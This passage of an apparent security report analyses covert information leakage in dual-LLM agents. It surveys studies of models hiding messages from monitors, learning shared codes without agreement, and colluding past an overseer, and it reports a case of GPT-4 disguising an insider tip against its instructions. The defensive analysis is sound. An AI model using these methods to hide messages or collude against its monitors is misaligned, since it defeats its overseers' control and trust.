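| Tagged, with a branch | The plan sends the number 1 or the number 0, depending on the answer | Leaks, although every message passes the tag check |

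The tagged agent is secure because it never sends any reply, even an honest one. Explicit secrecy misses the leak in the agent with a branch. That agent sends either 1 or 0, which are both public constants, so neither message contains private data, but the attacker learns one bit about the notes from which one arrives. CaMeL has a strict mode, meant to close this gap, that also marks a value as private when a private condition decided whether the program would produce it. Dongol leaves this mode for future work.

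Dongol's observer is an outsider, but if the planner takes the observer's place, the three cases match the laboratory's choices. An agent whose planner reads typed answers resembles the untagged case. An agent whose planner reads nothing derived from the supplier file resembles the tagged case, and is safe but can't compare offers. An agent that keeps its variables opaque and lets the interpreter branch on them resembles the last case, as long as the planner can see which branch the interpreter took. This is only an analogy, because Dongol excludes untrusted planners.

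#### Errors, counts and timing

Other examples in the same study show that whether an agent counts as leaking can easily change with what the observer can see. One agent attempts an internal call that succeeds or fails depending on a private setting. An observer who sees only messages learns nothing, but one who can also see errors learns the setting. Another agent sends one more message for one value of the secret than for another. Dongol's basic observer model does not detect this leak because it compares only runs with the same number of messages, though he points out that a real recipient would notice. A third agent sends the reply its user approved, but sends it one step early if a secret matches that reply, which only an observer with a clock can detect.

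A planner sees much of this in normal operation. FIDES notifies the planner when it blocks a call, so that the planner can try something else. It also replaces only the untrusted fields with variable names, so a planner given a list of emails can still count them. The planner can also use visible fields instead of hidden ones. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It treated one large amount as suspicious and changed the password without opening any description.

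The controller can close most of these routes by giving the planner the same completion notice after every query, whether or not the query succeeded. The planner then can't recover from errors, because it isn't told about them. To limit leaks through timing, the controller can delay messages randomly or release them on a fixed schedule. According to Metere, a random delay lowers the capacity of a timing channel in proportion to the length of delay the operator will tolerate, while a fixed schedule removes any dependence on when the agent sent the messages. The fixed schedule is more thorough but slower, because every query takes as long as the slowest one the schedule allows for.

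Hiding the answers altogether considerably reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. When Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and without policy checks, a basic planner that read everything completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. A planner restricted to opaque variables, with no quarantined instance to query, completed 57.4% and 38.1%. Newer, better models use variables more skilfully than GPT-4o, but they too can only guess at data-dependent tasks.

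### Narrowing the answers

If the planner has to read an answer, the developer can still reduce how much information it carries. The remedies below apply to typed answers. Free text has no fixed number of options, so the controller would have to rewrite it instead.

#### Coarser types

*MNC* (2026), a protocol for private communication between agents, observes that an agent authorized to read a record may still pass on more of it than the next step requires. The remedy is to ask for less information, for example by replacing the grade from 0 to 10 with three bands (0 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10), which lowers the total capacity over 100 pages from 346 bits to 158.

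Hidden capacity falls further because, when a checker would accept any of three neighbouring grades, all three often lie in the same band and the reader has no choice. Of the nine possible sets of three neighbouring grades, four cross a boundary between bands, and each of those leaves the reader one bit. If all nine sets are equally common, the average is 0.44 bits per page, or 44 bits over 100 pages instead of 158.

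In exchange, the planner can't rank suppliers within a band. This matters a great deal if the three best offers all fall into the top band, unless the planner only needs a shortlist. Jacob and colleagues' shopping and bug-fixing agents also differed in how much this kind of limit affected them.

Averaging works on the same principle. The shopping agent's planner uses the median score for each product. If ordinary software computes the two medians and passes on nothing else, each median has at most 21 possible values (0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10), so the pair carries at most 8.8 bits. A hundred separate reviews could have carried 692 bits. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, no later processing of the medians can restore the lost information. But a planner that sees only medians can't find out that one reviewer in twenty reported a dangerous fault.

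#### Exact rules and ordinary code

A grade leaves room for choice because "suitability" is vague. The developer can replace that criterion with a rule, such as two points for each of five listed specifications that the product meets. A careful checker would then accept only one grade in most cases, which brings the hidden capacity close to zero. Some capacity remains because the reader still has to decide whether an ambiguous data sheet meets a specification.

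The rule also removes part of the reason for using a language model. A model free to use its own judgement might notice that a product meets all five specifications but is still a poor fit for the experiment, whereas a rule covers only what its author thought of. Someone must also write a rule for each kind of material and keep it up to date.

The controller may not need a model to extract the price. If quotations come in a regular layout, a short program can copy the number. Metere explains that a program is easier to trust because an analyst can work out from its source code everything it could output, which nobody can do for a language model. The program still conveys the price, and someone may be able to infer ownership from it. But the program cannot choose between two acceptable outputs, so its hidden capacity is zero.

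Parsing code breaks when a supplier changes its template, and it doesn't help with free-form letters. The developer should also write the code, or at least review it, because a planner that writes its own extraction code is again choosing its own questions.

#### A random choice among accepted values

Where a task still requires judgement, the controller can make the final choice instead of the reader. If 6, 7 and 8 are all defensible grades, the controller picks one at random. The grade the planner sees then depends on which grades are defensible, but no longer on which of them the reader prefers.

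This removes the hidden capacity only if the range comes from something other than the reader, such as a written rule or an independent assessment, because a reader that reports its own range can choose which range to report. An independent assessment requires a second reader to read every page, and that reader also needs access to the protected file.

A simpler version adds a random error of up to one point to the reader's grade. With three acceptable grades in the middle of the scale, this reduces the most the reader can convey from 1.58 bits to two thirds of a bit per page, or about 67 bits over 100 pages. It also makes the grades wrong by two thirds of a point on average. In both versions, the controller has to store the number it drew and reuse it whenever the planner repeats the question. Otherwise the planner could ask many times and average the noise away.

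#### A bit budget

The remaining remedy is to limit the total number of bits. The controller counts $\log_2 K$ bits for each answer the planner reads, where $K$ is the number of possible answers, and stops when the total reaches the limit. With a 40-bit limit, the ordering agent could return 40 yes-or-no answers or eleven grades.

*L3M* argues for charging when an agent reads protected data, because nobody can tell which of a model's later outputs depend on data it has already read. An agent that reads 64 bytes of private data and then sends two 50-byte requests has leaked at most 64 bytes, not 100. In a dual-LLM agent, the corresponding moment is when the planner reads an answer. The paper adds that the bound holds only if nothing bypasses the meter, which is the condition that matters most in practice. A controller that charges for grades but lets error messages and timing through without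 charging for them limits only part of the flow.

A budget also has to cover the whole time that the secret matters. Metere describes one that refills over time, which limits how fast an agent could smuggle out a long item such as a cryptographic key or a customer record. But some secrets, such as who owns a supplier, may stay the same for years, and a budget that refills by 40 bits a day would let an agent pass on 1,200 bits in a month.

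A fixed budget would leave most of the laboratory's work unfinished, because it allows only eleven grades for a hundred pages. Even so, 40 bits would protect less than they seem to. Used perfectly, they could cut the 52 trillion possible ownership patterns of the earlier example down to about 47. A budget works best when the secret is much longer than the answers the task requires. It can't protect a fact such as whether suppliers A and B have the same owner, because any budget that allows one yes-or-no answer is large enough to reveal it.

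## How well language models hide and recover messages

To hide a message in its answers, the quarantined instance has to encode it in the choices it is free to make, and the planner has to decode it. Researchers have tested both skills on models from GPT-2 to those of 2026. Success rates depend heavily on how much help the models had and on whether the message had to go undetected or only had to be received.

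### The prisoners' problem

The standard example comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they write to each other. In the version retold in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), the warden moves them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. They can't just encrypt their letters, because the warden would notice the encryption. In the laboratory's ordering agent, the quarantined reader corresponds to Alice, the planner to Bob and the controller to the warden.

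The original result concerned letters that carry extra bits to prove they are genuine. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons summarises it as a trade-off. If a letter has $r$ bits of proof, the prisoners can use $\ell$ of them for a secret, which leaves $r-\ell$ bits of proof and does not affect the open message. For example, an 8-bit secret in a letter with 20 bits of proof leaves 12. A grade involves a similar trade-off, since any part of it that depends on who owns a supplier no longer reflects a judgement about the product.

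Motwani and colleagues extend the problem to networks of AI agents. They classify wardens by whether they see only the messages or can also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate what it would do, and by whether they can alter messages or only watch. The controller of a dual-LLM agent can read and alter everything that passes between the two instances. It can inspect their internal states only if the laboratory has access to the models' parameters, which it would not have with a model rented from another company.

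### Cachin's measure of security

Cachin treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a message, that Alice is writing normally or that she is hiding something. Let $P_C(q)$ be the probability that an honest sender writes $q$, and $P_S(q)$ the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The measure is the relative entropy between the two:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_q P_C(q)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(q)}{P_S(q)}$$

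The relative entropy $D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Cachin calls a system $\varepsilon$-secure if $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if $D$ is zero.

Suppose that 6, 7 and 8 are all defensible grades for a certain kind of page. An honest reader gives a 7 half the time, and a 6 or an 8 a quarter of the time each. A reader that uses the grade to carry a message gives each of the three equally often. Then

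$$D = \tfrac12 \log_2\frac{1/2}{1/3} + 2\cdot\tfrac14 \log_2\frac{1/4}{1/3} \approx 0.292 - 0.208 \approx 0.085 \text{ bits.}$$

A single grade gives the warden almost no evidence of whether the reader is honest. But the relative entropies of independent grades add up, and a hundred grades come to 8.5 bits. The warden can count the 7s among them, expecting about 50 from an honest reader and 33 from a dishonest one. If it raises the alarm at 41 or fewer, it will wrongly accuse about 4% of honest readers and miss about 4% of dishonest ones.

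If the reader's hidden choices had the same frequencies as honest ones, $D$ would be zero and counting grades would not reveal them. The reader could still convey up to 1.5 bits per grade, compared with 1.58 without this restriction. However, a language model may not be able to control its choices that precisely.

The measure also assumes that the warden knows what honest messages look like. Cachin says that the value of a formal treatment like this depends on how accurately it models real data. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this requirement is circular for the reasoning text of language models, because collecting a sample of honest text requires already knowing which texts hide something. Normal text also differs considerably from one model to the next. An honest sample is easier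 to get for grades, because the laboratory could have people grade the same pages without seeing the sensitive correspondence, then compare how often each grade occurs.

In Cachin's model, Alice and Bob share a secret key from the start. Most experiments with language models similarly give the two sides a rule for hiding the message.

### Models told to hide a message

Motwani and colleagues tested how well six models could hide messages when told to do so. The strongest was GPT-4, released in 2023. In the group trials, a sender had to get a message to a receiver while an overseer model watched, and a trial counted as a success only if the message stayed secret. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time. It could not carry out symmetric-key encryption, in which both sides use the same secret key, without a tool to do the computing, so it could not use the methods with the strongest security guarantees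 on its own. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of the time, but that GPT-4 had improved enough on its predecessors to justify repeated testing.

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues repeated the tests on later models. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, credit them with showing that frontier models can pass hidden messages.

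*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models with the phrases and instructions used by Zolkowski and colleagues. Each model received an everyday request, a rule for encoding text and a private phrase of one to four words, at most 20 characters long. It had to answer the request normally while hiding the phrase in the answer. The same model then received the answer and the rule, and tried to recover the phrase. The experiment covered six rules and produced 400 answers per model and rule, or 7,200 in total.

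| Model | Phrases recovered, out of 2,400 | Under the least successful rule | Under the most successful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,140 (89%) | 83% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,411 (59%) | 5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 (53%) | 9% | 83% |

The difference between Gemini's 89% and GPT-4's 26% doesn't show progress in hiding messages, because Tailor and colleagues counted a phrase as recovered whether or not anyone would have noticed it. Under four of the rules, 1,909 of 4,800 answers openly contained the coded phrase as a string of code or a run of nonsense words, which is closer to writing in cipher than to steganography.

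Another 706 answers contained the phrase in a less obvious form that the rule had not spelled out, and Gemini wrote 675 of them. Tailor and colleagues had a monitor model score such answers for suspiciousness alongside ordinary answers from the model that wrote them. They did not give the monitor the phrase or the rule. Gemini's answers took six forms. For five of them, the monitor gave the answer with the hidden phrase the higher score in at least 93% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For the sixth, it did so in only 72%, where guessing would give 50%.

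The same experiment suggests that receiving a message can be harder than sending one. In 168 answers, a program that knew the phrase could reconstruct it, but the model that had written the answer could not. Tailor and colleagues then gave two of the models 72 texts by Gemini, told them exactly where to look and what to do, and separated the task into finding the hidden symbols and decoding them. GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 72 messages when it was given the correct symbols, but only 29 when it had to find them itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded 56 and 25, respectively.

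Even when a model recovers a hidden message correctly, it may have guessed part of it. When Tailor and colleagues replaced the whole hidden phrase in a text, Gemini returned the new phrase in 48 of 49 cases. But when they changed a single letter, it returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in four. The model probably reads most of a phrase and fills in the rest with something that makes sense. This works for English phrases, which are full of clues, but it would work less well for a list of which suppliers belong together, because a small error produces a different list that looks just as plausible.

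#### Short messages that escape notice

Schulz and colleagues measured accuracy and suspicion together. They tested eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and left out Claude models because these often refused to attempt the task. Each model had to hide ten values in one or two opening sentences on the topic of a user's question. A second model scored the text for suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted text scoring 3 or less as covert.

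When the prompt supplied the values to encode, several combinations of model and encoding scheme were both accurate and covert. A passage carrying ten values drawn from five symbols holds about 23 bits, so two passages could hold the complete ownership pattern of the laboratory's twenty suppliers, which takes about 46. These results are fairly strong evidence that models can already send hidden messages to a planner that reads free-text summaries. They are weaker evidence that models can hide messages in grades, because the schemes relied on features of running text that numbers lack.

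#### Hidden reasoning

Models are much worse at working something out inside text that appears to be about something else, which Schulz and colleagues call steganographic reasoning, than at hiding a value they already know. When the same test required the model to compute the values step by step, almost no combination was both accurate and covert. The models got the first few values right, but their accuracy then fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues think that the models computed those first values internally and only wrote down the results. They also repeated the earlier experiment by Zolkowski and colleagues, in which models at best kept track of a two-valued state through a few updates, and concluded that the small gain reported there was probably not due to hidden reasoning.

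The distinction matters for the ordering agent if the laboratory logs what the reader writes while it thinks. A reader that can think in private only has to hide the result, but one whose every word is logged would also have to work out who owns which firm from years of letters without writing any of it down, or else disguise the work. The log would offer less protection for a fact that one letter states outright, because the reader wouldn't have to work it out.

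One cover task was an exception: a packing puzzle in which the model tries out several selections of items and is free to try any it likes. GPT-5.5 kept a hidden running record correct through all 24 steps, which none of the other eight models did. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, against 46% when it had to answer without any working. Schulz and colleagues attribute the result to the puzzle's many arbitrary choices, which the model can use without also having to keep prose coherent. An arbitrary choice among acceptable grades seems fairly similar, so the poor results on prose are not good evidence that typed answers are safe.

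### Models rewarded for hiding a message

Reinforcement learning scores each of a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can reinforce message hiding on purpose or by accident, depending on what they score.

Schulz and colleagues deliberately trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to hide messages from a monitor. They rewarded it for every value it encoded correctly and reduced the reward as the monitor's suspicion rose. The model learned to hide five given binary values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When it had to compute the values, its accuracy was still only 69% after 760 steps. The model also quickly learned to pass messages to a fresh copy of itself using a scheme it had to invent. The copy received a description of the scheme, but in a dual-LLM agent the quarantined reader would have no open way to send one.

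They also ran a version of the packing puzzle in which they described an encoding scheme to the model but rewarded only the correct final answer, not the hidden record of the steps in between. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was always right by step 30 and had started keeping the hidden record on its own, because the record helped it reach the answer.

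Other experimenters did not ask for hiding at all. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained small models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, to write out their reasoning before they answered. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards a correct answer and $p_{\text{CoT}}$ is a penalty for using words from a list in the reasoning (CoT stands for chain of thought). The listed words were ones that the model would normally need. In one task, the model followed a series of coin flips and reported the final side. In another it multiplied numbers, and in a third it answered questions about what the characters in a story believed, with a penalty for writing certain characters' names.

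The models stopped using most of the penalised words but kept conveying the same information in other terms. To test whether the coin-flip model relied on its new terms, Skaf and colleagues started its reasoning with the same term for every problem. Its accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A neutral opening had no such effect. In the story task, the model also disguised names that had never been penalised in training.

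The checker in these experiments was a list of forbidden strings, and a person could often have followed the disguised reasoning easily, so Schulz and colleagues do not class it as steganographic reasoning. The effect was also hard to produce in the coin-flip task, where only one of three runs succeeded in the six hours allowed. Still, the models had no instruction to hide anything. The score rewarded correct answers and penalised the usual way of reaching them, but it never directly rewarded hiding.

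In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025), Mathew and colleagues found hidden messaging between agents, which matters more for collusion than a model hiding messages for itself. They used two kinds of reinforcement learning. One changed the model's parameters, and the other only added the results of earlier attempts to the prompt. Schulz and colleagues describe the hidden messaging as emerging from training against a monitor. Mathew and colleagues also tested whether defences such as rewriting the messages would stop it.

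#### Whether a dual-LLM product would have such a reward

Building an agent from already trained models does not, by default, involve training them further. For instance, the reader in Microsoft's sample code for FIDES is an existing model, and running the agent does not change it. The first reward used by Schulz and colleagues also has no natural counterpart in a product, because a developer would have to reward the leak itself.

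The reward used by Skaf and colleagues is much easier to imagine. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes both instances together on past orders and scores them on price and punctual delivery. It then notices that the reader's comments keep mentioning who owns a supplier, and subtracts points for each mention. If knowing the owners helps the planner get better prices, the pair scores highest by continuing to pass on the information in words that aren't penalized, an incentive the laboratory would have created while trying to protect the secret.

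Removing the comment field would be safer than using training to deal with such mentions, because no score would then depend on how the reader phrases a protected fact. But this would not address training that took place before the laboratory got the model. Skaf and colleagues note that DeepSeek has rewarded coherence in its models' reasoning text, and they worry that a habit learned under a harmless penalty could carry over to more serious matters. So far, they have shown a habit carrying over only to new names in the same kind of story.

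If the controller keeps a history of past orders and their outcomes and includes it in both instances' prompts, the instances can adjust to each other without training while the agent is running, as the pairs in Dineen and colleagues' guessing experiment did.

### Hiding without an instruction

The most worrying result for a developer would be a model that hides messages without being told to, but the evidence for this is the weakest. Motwani and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 acted as an investment assistant. Its prompt contained inside information about a company, several instructions not to share it, and a notice that an overseer was watching the output. When asked for advice on that company, the model refused to reveal anything. When the prompt also included background that the model shared with the user and that the overseer supposedly lacked, the model passed the tip to the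 user in disguised form, despite its instructions.

This was a single qualitative scenario, and the experimenters had given the model an easy way to hide the message. In some versions they also suggested harmless topics to discuss. The receiver was a human user who wanted the tip, so the model could have been trying to be helpful, which is what its training rewards. A quarantined reader has a similar incentive to help if its query explains the planner's goal, but less of one if the query asks only for a grade.

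Even the experiments that don't instruct the model to hide anything put some pressure on it, either through a score or through a request it could satisfy only by disclosing information. Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Their possible explanations include that current training puts little pressure on models to hide their reasoning and that the skill is hard to learn.

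### The missing test of an actual pair

None of the experiments by Motwani, Tailor, Schulz, Skaf and their colleagues paired a privileged instance with a quarantined one. The experiment by Tailor and colleagues is the closest in structure, with one instance writing and another reading, but both instances worked with free text and had no tools or shared task.

Some of the differences make hiding a message easier in the experiments than it would be in the ordering agent. Tailor and colleagues told the receiver that the text contained a hidden phrase, roughly how long it was and which rule the sender had used. The laboratory's planner wouldn't be told this. The senders also received a ready-made secret of a few words and could put all of it into one text. A FIDES reader answers one query at a time, and if it keeps no memory between queries, it can't track how much of a longer message it has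 already sent. It could still base each grade on who owns the supplier it is grading.

Other differences have the opposite effect. The senders in these experiments usually had one attempt per message, whereas an ordering agent may grade thousands of pages about the same twenty suppliers, and repetition can make a faint pattern readable. The models Tailor and colleagues tested were also among the smaller ones on sale, and Schulz and colleagues could afford to train only models below the frontier.

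The laboratory could easily test this directly. It could prepare two versions of an invented supplier file that differ only in who owns whom. The reader would grade every page, and the planner would then have to guess the owners from the grades. The laboratory would run the test first with ordinary instructions, then after telling both instances to pass on the ownership pattern by any means the format allows. If the planner did no better than chance even then, the format would be protecting the secret however willing these models were to share it. If the planner succeeded only when the instances were told to pass on the pattern, secrecy would depend on whether the models were disposed to do so.

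## Whether two instances share a code, and whether a different model prevents it

Unlike Cachin's prisoners, the reader and the planner in a dual-LLM agent do not start with a shared key, and nobody gives them a rule for hiding messages. The fourth premise therefore holds only if they get their code from some other source.

The two instances might already associate the same things with the same answers, because they are copies of one model or at least learned from similar text. Or they might work out a code by trial and error while doing their job. A developer could use a different model as the reader to counter shared associations, or clear the instances' memories to counter trial and error.

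### What identical weights provide

Copies of a model have the same weights, the trained numbers that determine its responses, so a reader that wants to know how the planner would interpret a 6 rather than an 8 could, in principle, check its own reaction. The economist Thomas Schelling called a choice that stands out to everyone involved a focal point. For example, two people offered a prize for independently naming the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

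Identical weights don't guarantee such a match, because a language model usually draws its answer at random from a range of likely ones. If one instance picks option $j$ with probability $p_j$ and the other picks it with probability $q_j$, they match with probability

$$\sum_j p_j q_j.$$

Suppose a model picks one option 60% of the time and each of four others 10% of the time. Two copies choosing independently would match 40% of the time. A different model that always picked the most likely option would match the first model 60% of the time, so a copy is not necessarily the best partner.

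The instances also have different contexts, and the same weights can respond quite differently to them. The reader's context contains a query and the supplier file, while the planner's contains the laboratory's request and its own plan. Neither instance can check that the other has settled on the same convention unless information comes back across the barrier.

In tests on models from 2025, when both sides held the same key, models from DeepSeek and Google decoded short messages from OpenAI's o3-mini about as often as another instance of o3-mini did. Being the same model helped somewhat when each side had to come up with the key alone. GPT-4.1 could decode half of the messages it had correctly encoded, and other models did worse. Extra training on a narrow set of texts made GPT-4.1 more likely to settle on one particular key, and no other model could read its messages after that training.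 So two instances can get a private code more easily from unusual training than from just being the same model.

A code also has to specify which fact the message is about. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that shared associations can do this without using any of the channel's capacity. If one damaging fact stands out to both parties, the sender only has to transmit its value, which may take a single bit. A limit on leaked bits therefore limits harm only if the sender does not choose strategically what to leak, the parties cannot single out the same harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to carry that fact.

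This is an argument, not an experiment, but it affects how a developer should set up the ordering agent. The planner does not know what the supplier file contains, so a developer who writes "you must not learn who owns which supplier" into its instructions tells it which fact to look for. The developer can instead put the rule in the controller, where neither instance reads it.

### How often models agree without communicating

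Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, measured focal points in more than 20 models. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version of each question, a player scored only by choosing the same option as an unseen partner. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the chance that two randomly selected players match is

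$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Multiplying the rate at which two answers match by the number of options gives a score of about 1 for random choice. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, a group of Llama models from Meta scored 2.50, and a group of Qwen models from Alibaba scored 2.14. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means that two answers match half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for random choice.

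Those two scores compare models with others in their own family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, agreement was lower, but the mixed group still coordinated about as well as people in Amsterdam. People in Nottingham did clearly better than the models, on tasks where the right choice often depended on culture. When asked to coordinate on one of five prizes, people mostly chose money and would have matched 87% of the time, while the models tended to choose chocolate and would have matched 54%.

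More step-by-step reasoning did not improve agreement. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then picked the first option in the list, which doesn't help when the partner sees the list in a different order. Agreement on when to meet during the week rose to about 95% when a short addition to the prompt asked the models to answer as people from the city in question. In a dual-LLM agent, the developer writes the standing prompts for both the reader and the planner, so any background they share could make the two instances' associations more alike, even if the models come from different companies.

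These were open coordination games with one choice each, and the models knew their choices should match. Hiding a message requires them to agree on a whole set of meanings.

### Expectations about a whole code

Dineen and colleagues tested agreement of this kind directly. They asked separate instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four numbered values with four sentences, some as the sender and others as the receiver. The instances knew that they were supposed to coordinate, but could not confer. The measure was the probability that a receiver would recover a value drawn at random,

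$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s}\sum_{m} q^S(m \mid s)\, q^R(s \mid m),$$

where $K$ is the number of values, $q^S(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the sender uses message $m$ for value $s$, and $q^R(s \mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver reads it as $s$.

The researchers then made a sender use either the matching that both roles favoured or one that conflicted with it, and tested a new receiver with no experience. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

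| Subject of the sentences | Agreement when asked separately | Recovery at the start, favoured code | Recovery at the start, conflicting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, from clear skies to a thunderstorm | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Times of day, from dawn to midnight | 82% | 97% | 0% |
| Compass directions | 100% | 59% | 19% |
| Outcome of an inspection | 65% | 25% | 31% |

With weather sentences, the receiver's expectations about the code let it understand one it had never seen. When the code conflicted with those expectations, the receiver guessed wrong every time, although feedback on its guesses corrected this by the eighth round. The inspection sentences all meant much the same and had no obvious order. Instances agreed on them fairly often when asked separately, but this agreement did not carry over to the game.

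Expectations mattered more with 64 sentences because there was too much to learn. Receivers started at 94% when the code followed the natural order of the sentences and ended at 100%. When the researchers shifted the same code by half its length, receivers started at 0% and reached only 3% after 24 rounds.

Grades have a natural order too. If the withheld fact is also a matter of degree, such as how large a share of one supplier another owns, both instances might use a higher grade to mean more. There is no such order if the fact is which of several firms is the parent company, but the instances might still agree on a code. Pairs of Sol instances choosing their own codes for 64 meaningless strings of letters started at 91%, and Dineen and colleagues suggest alphabetical order as one possible basis. However, a grade is harder to repurpose than a sentence about the weather, because the planner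 would already interpret it as a rating of how suitable a product is.

### Learning a code from one bit per round

Dineen and colleagues' main experiment was the guessing game in which Sol pairs colluded without an agreement. It used four private values and four summaries of the same inspection report. The only feedback was one bit per round, which showed both sides whether the guess was right. The researchers drew a new value and shuffled the summaries every round, so the pairs could not rely for long on list order or a run of lucky guesses to pass a message.

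Nine model pairings each played 15 games of 24 rounds, and each pair was then tested on fresh values without further feedback. Six pairings did better than chance. Sol paired with Sol recovered the value 95% of the time.

Learning such a code is not difficult in itself. Suppose the sender sticks to one meaning per sentence, and the receiver tries the possible values for each sentence in turn, remembering what worked. After a sentence has appeared $n$ times, the receiver will understand it next time with probability

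$$\min\left(\frac{n+1}{K},\,1\right).$$

With four values and four sentences, this simple bookkeeping averages 71% accuracy after eight rounds. A receiver that also rules out meanings it has already assigned to other sentences reaches 97%. In a set of 20 games, the Sol pairs had reached only 54% after eight rounds, probably because the sender was also still changing its choices.

The bookkeeping fails when there are too many possible messages, because each new wording has to be learned separately. Restricting the reader to eleven grades reduces how much it can convey, but it also makes a code easier to learn because the planner has only eleven messages to interpret. The honest content of the grades makes a code harder to learn. A 7 mostly means that the product is fairly suitable, so the planner would have to find a small hidden pattern in grades that vary for legitimate reasons.

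#### Updates the sender wrote itself

In a second experiment, a security firm's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had to keep this confidential. In each of a game's 60 rounds, it wrote a one-sentence summary of the same public report for a customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. The two agents scored as a team when the customer's agent blocked the malicious connection. A monitor checked every summary but could see only the summary and the report.

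Across ten games between Sol instances, final accuracy was 98.8%, and the monitor approved every final update. The control tests show where the information was:

- When the receiver got the same updates without its history of earlier rounds, its accuracy fell to 26.2%.
- A standard reply in place of the sender's update gave 27.5%, so the public report and the receiver's history were not enough.
- An update written for a different connection led the receiver to that connection in all 160 tests.

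The researchers excluded updates that contained recognisable codes or added claims the report did not support. That left 228 updates from Sol and from Terra, another GPT-5.6 model. These read as ordinary sentences to anyone who had not followed the earlier rounds. The receiver identified the connection from 220 of them with its history and from 63 without it.

The result depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier study with a different report and monitor, Sol pairs told to keep the value confidential met the researchers' standard for a working code in only two of 20 games. Pairs met it in all seven games when the instructions permitted signalling. The security experiment also showed the sender what the receiver had done each round. It told both agents that one of four connections was malicious, so, unlike a reader and planner in the ordering agent, they did not have to work out which fact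 was worth passing on.

### Memory and feedback in a dual-LLM agent

A FIDES reader answers one query and keeps nothing, so it cannot adjust its choices to what worked before, while the planner keeps its context at least until the task ends. Dineen and colleagues tested this arrangement in their sentence-choice game by clearing one side's history throughout.

| What each side remembered | Sol sending to Sol | Sonnet 5 sending to Sol |
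|---|---|---|
| Both kept their history | 94.7% | 49.2% |
| Only the receiver kept it | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Only the sender kept it | 24.7% | 25.4% |

The second row matches a dual-LLM agent. Starting the reader fresh every time reduced the leak considerably but did not remove it when both instances were Sol. Without a history, the sender picked the same sentence for one of the four values in 79 of 80 tests. For the other three, it usually chose by position in the list, which was useless because the list was shuffled. The receiver could therefore learn which sentence stood for that one value.

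The most that any receiver can extract from a sender's habits in one message is

$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}\max_{s}\, q^S(m \mid s).$$

If the sender always uses one sentence for one value and chooses at random for the other three, $V$ is 43.75%, close to the 38.8% that Sol achieved. Even a hundred rounds with the same secret would not raise a planner's accuracy above 50%, because the planner could only infer whether the secret was that one value and would otherwise have to guess among the other three.

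Clearing the reader's history thus turns a code that could keep improving into a fixed habit, which the laboratory can measure with invented supplier files and then correct for. If the reader chooses from a list, it also helps if the controller shuffles the options each time and translates the answer back. The controller cannot shuffle grades this way without giving the reader a new scale for every page.

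These precautions fail if the planner writes the queries, because it could tell each fresh reader what a 6 or an 8 should mean. The receiver in the game had no way to send the sender such instructions. Fixed questions would prevent this, and without them an explicit agreement would at least be visible in the controller's log.

The controller could also clear the planner's memory, but doing so only between tasks may be too late. In the security game, a receiver that kept only its latest eight rounds still got 95.6% right, and an agent that grades a hundred pages in one task goes through many more exchanges than that. Old answers are also worth keeping away from later planners, because a message can carry information before anyone has learned to read it. In 30 games between Sonnet and Sol, a mapping that the researchers fitted afterwards decoded fourth-round messages better than the receiver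 had at the time, by 9.7 percentage points.

#### Whether the planner finds out that it was right

The pairs in these games were told immediately and truthfully whether each guess was right. When Sol pairs continued from the eighth round without this feedback, their accuracy rose only from 54% to 58%, compared with 88% for pairs that still received it. Sonnet and Sol, playing without any scores from the start, stayed at exactly 25%.

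The ordering agent's planner gets much worse feedback. It may learn whether an order arrived, when and at what price, but these depend on stock and shipping as well as on who owns whom. If an outcome is misleading 30% of the time, it provides at most 0.12 bits instead of one, so learning would take at least eight times as many rounds. The feedback also arrives weeks later, by which time the controller may have cleared the context that held the grades. The reader gets no feedback unless someone puts past outcomes in its prompt.

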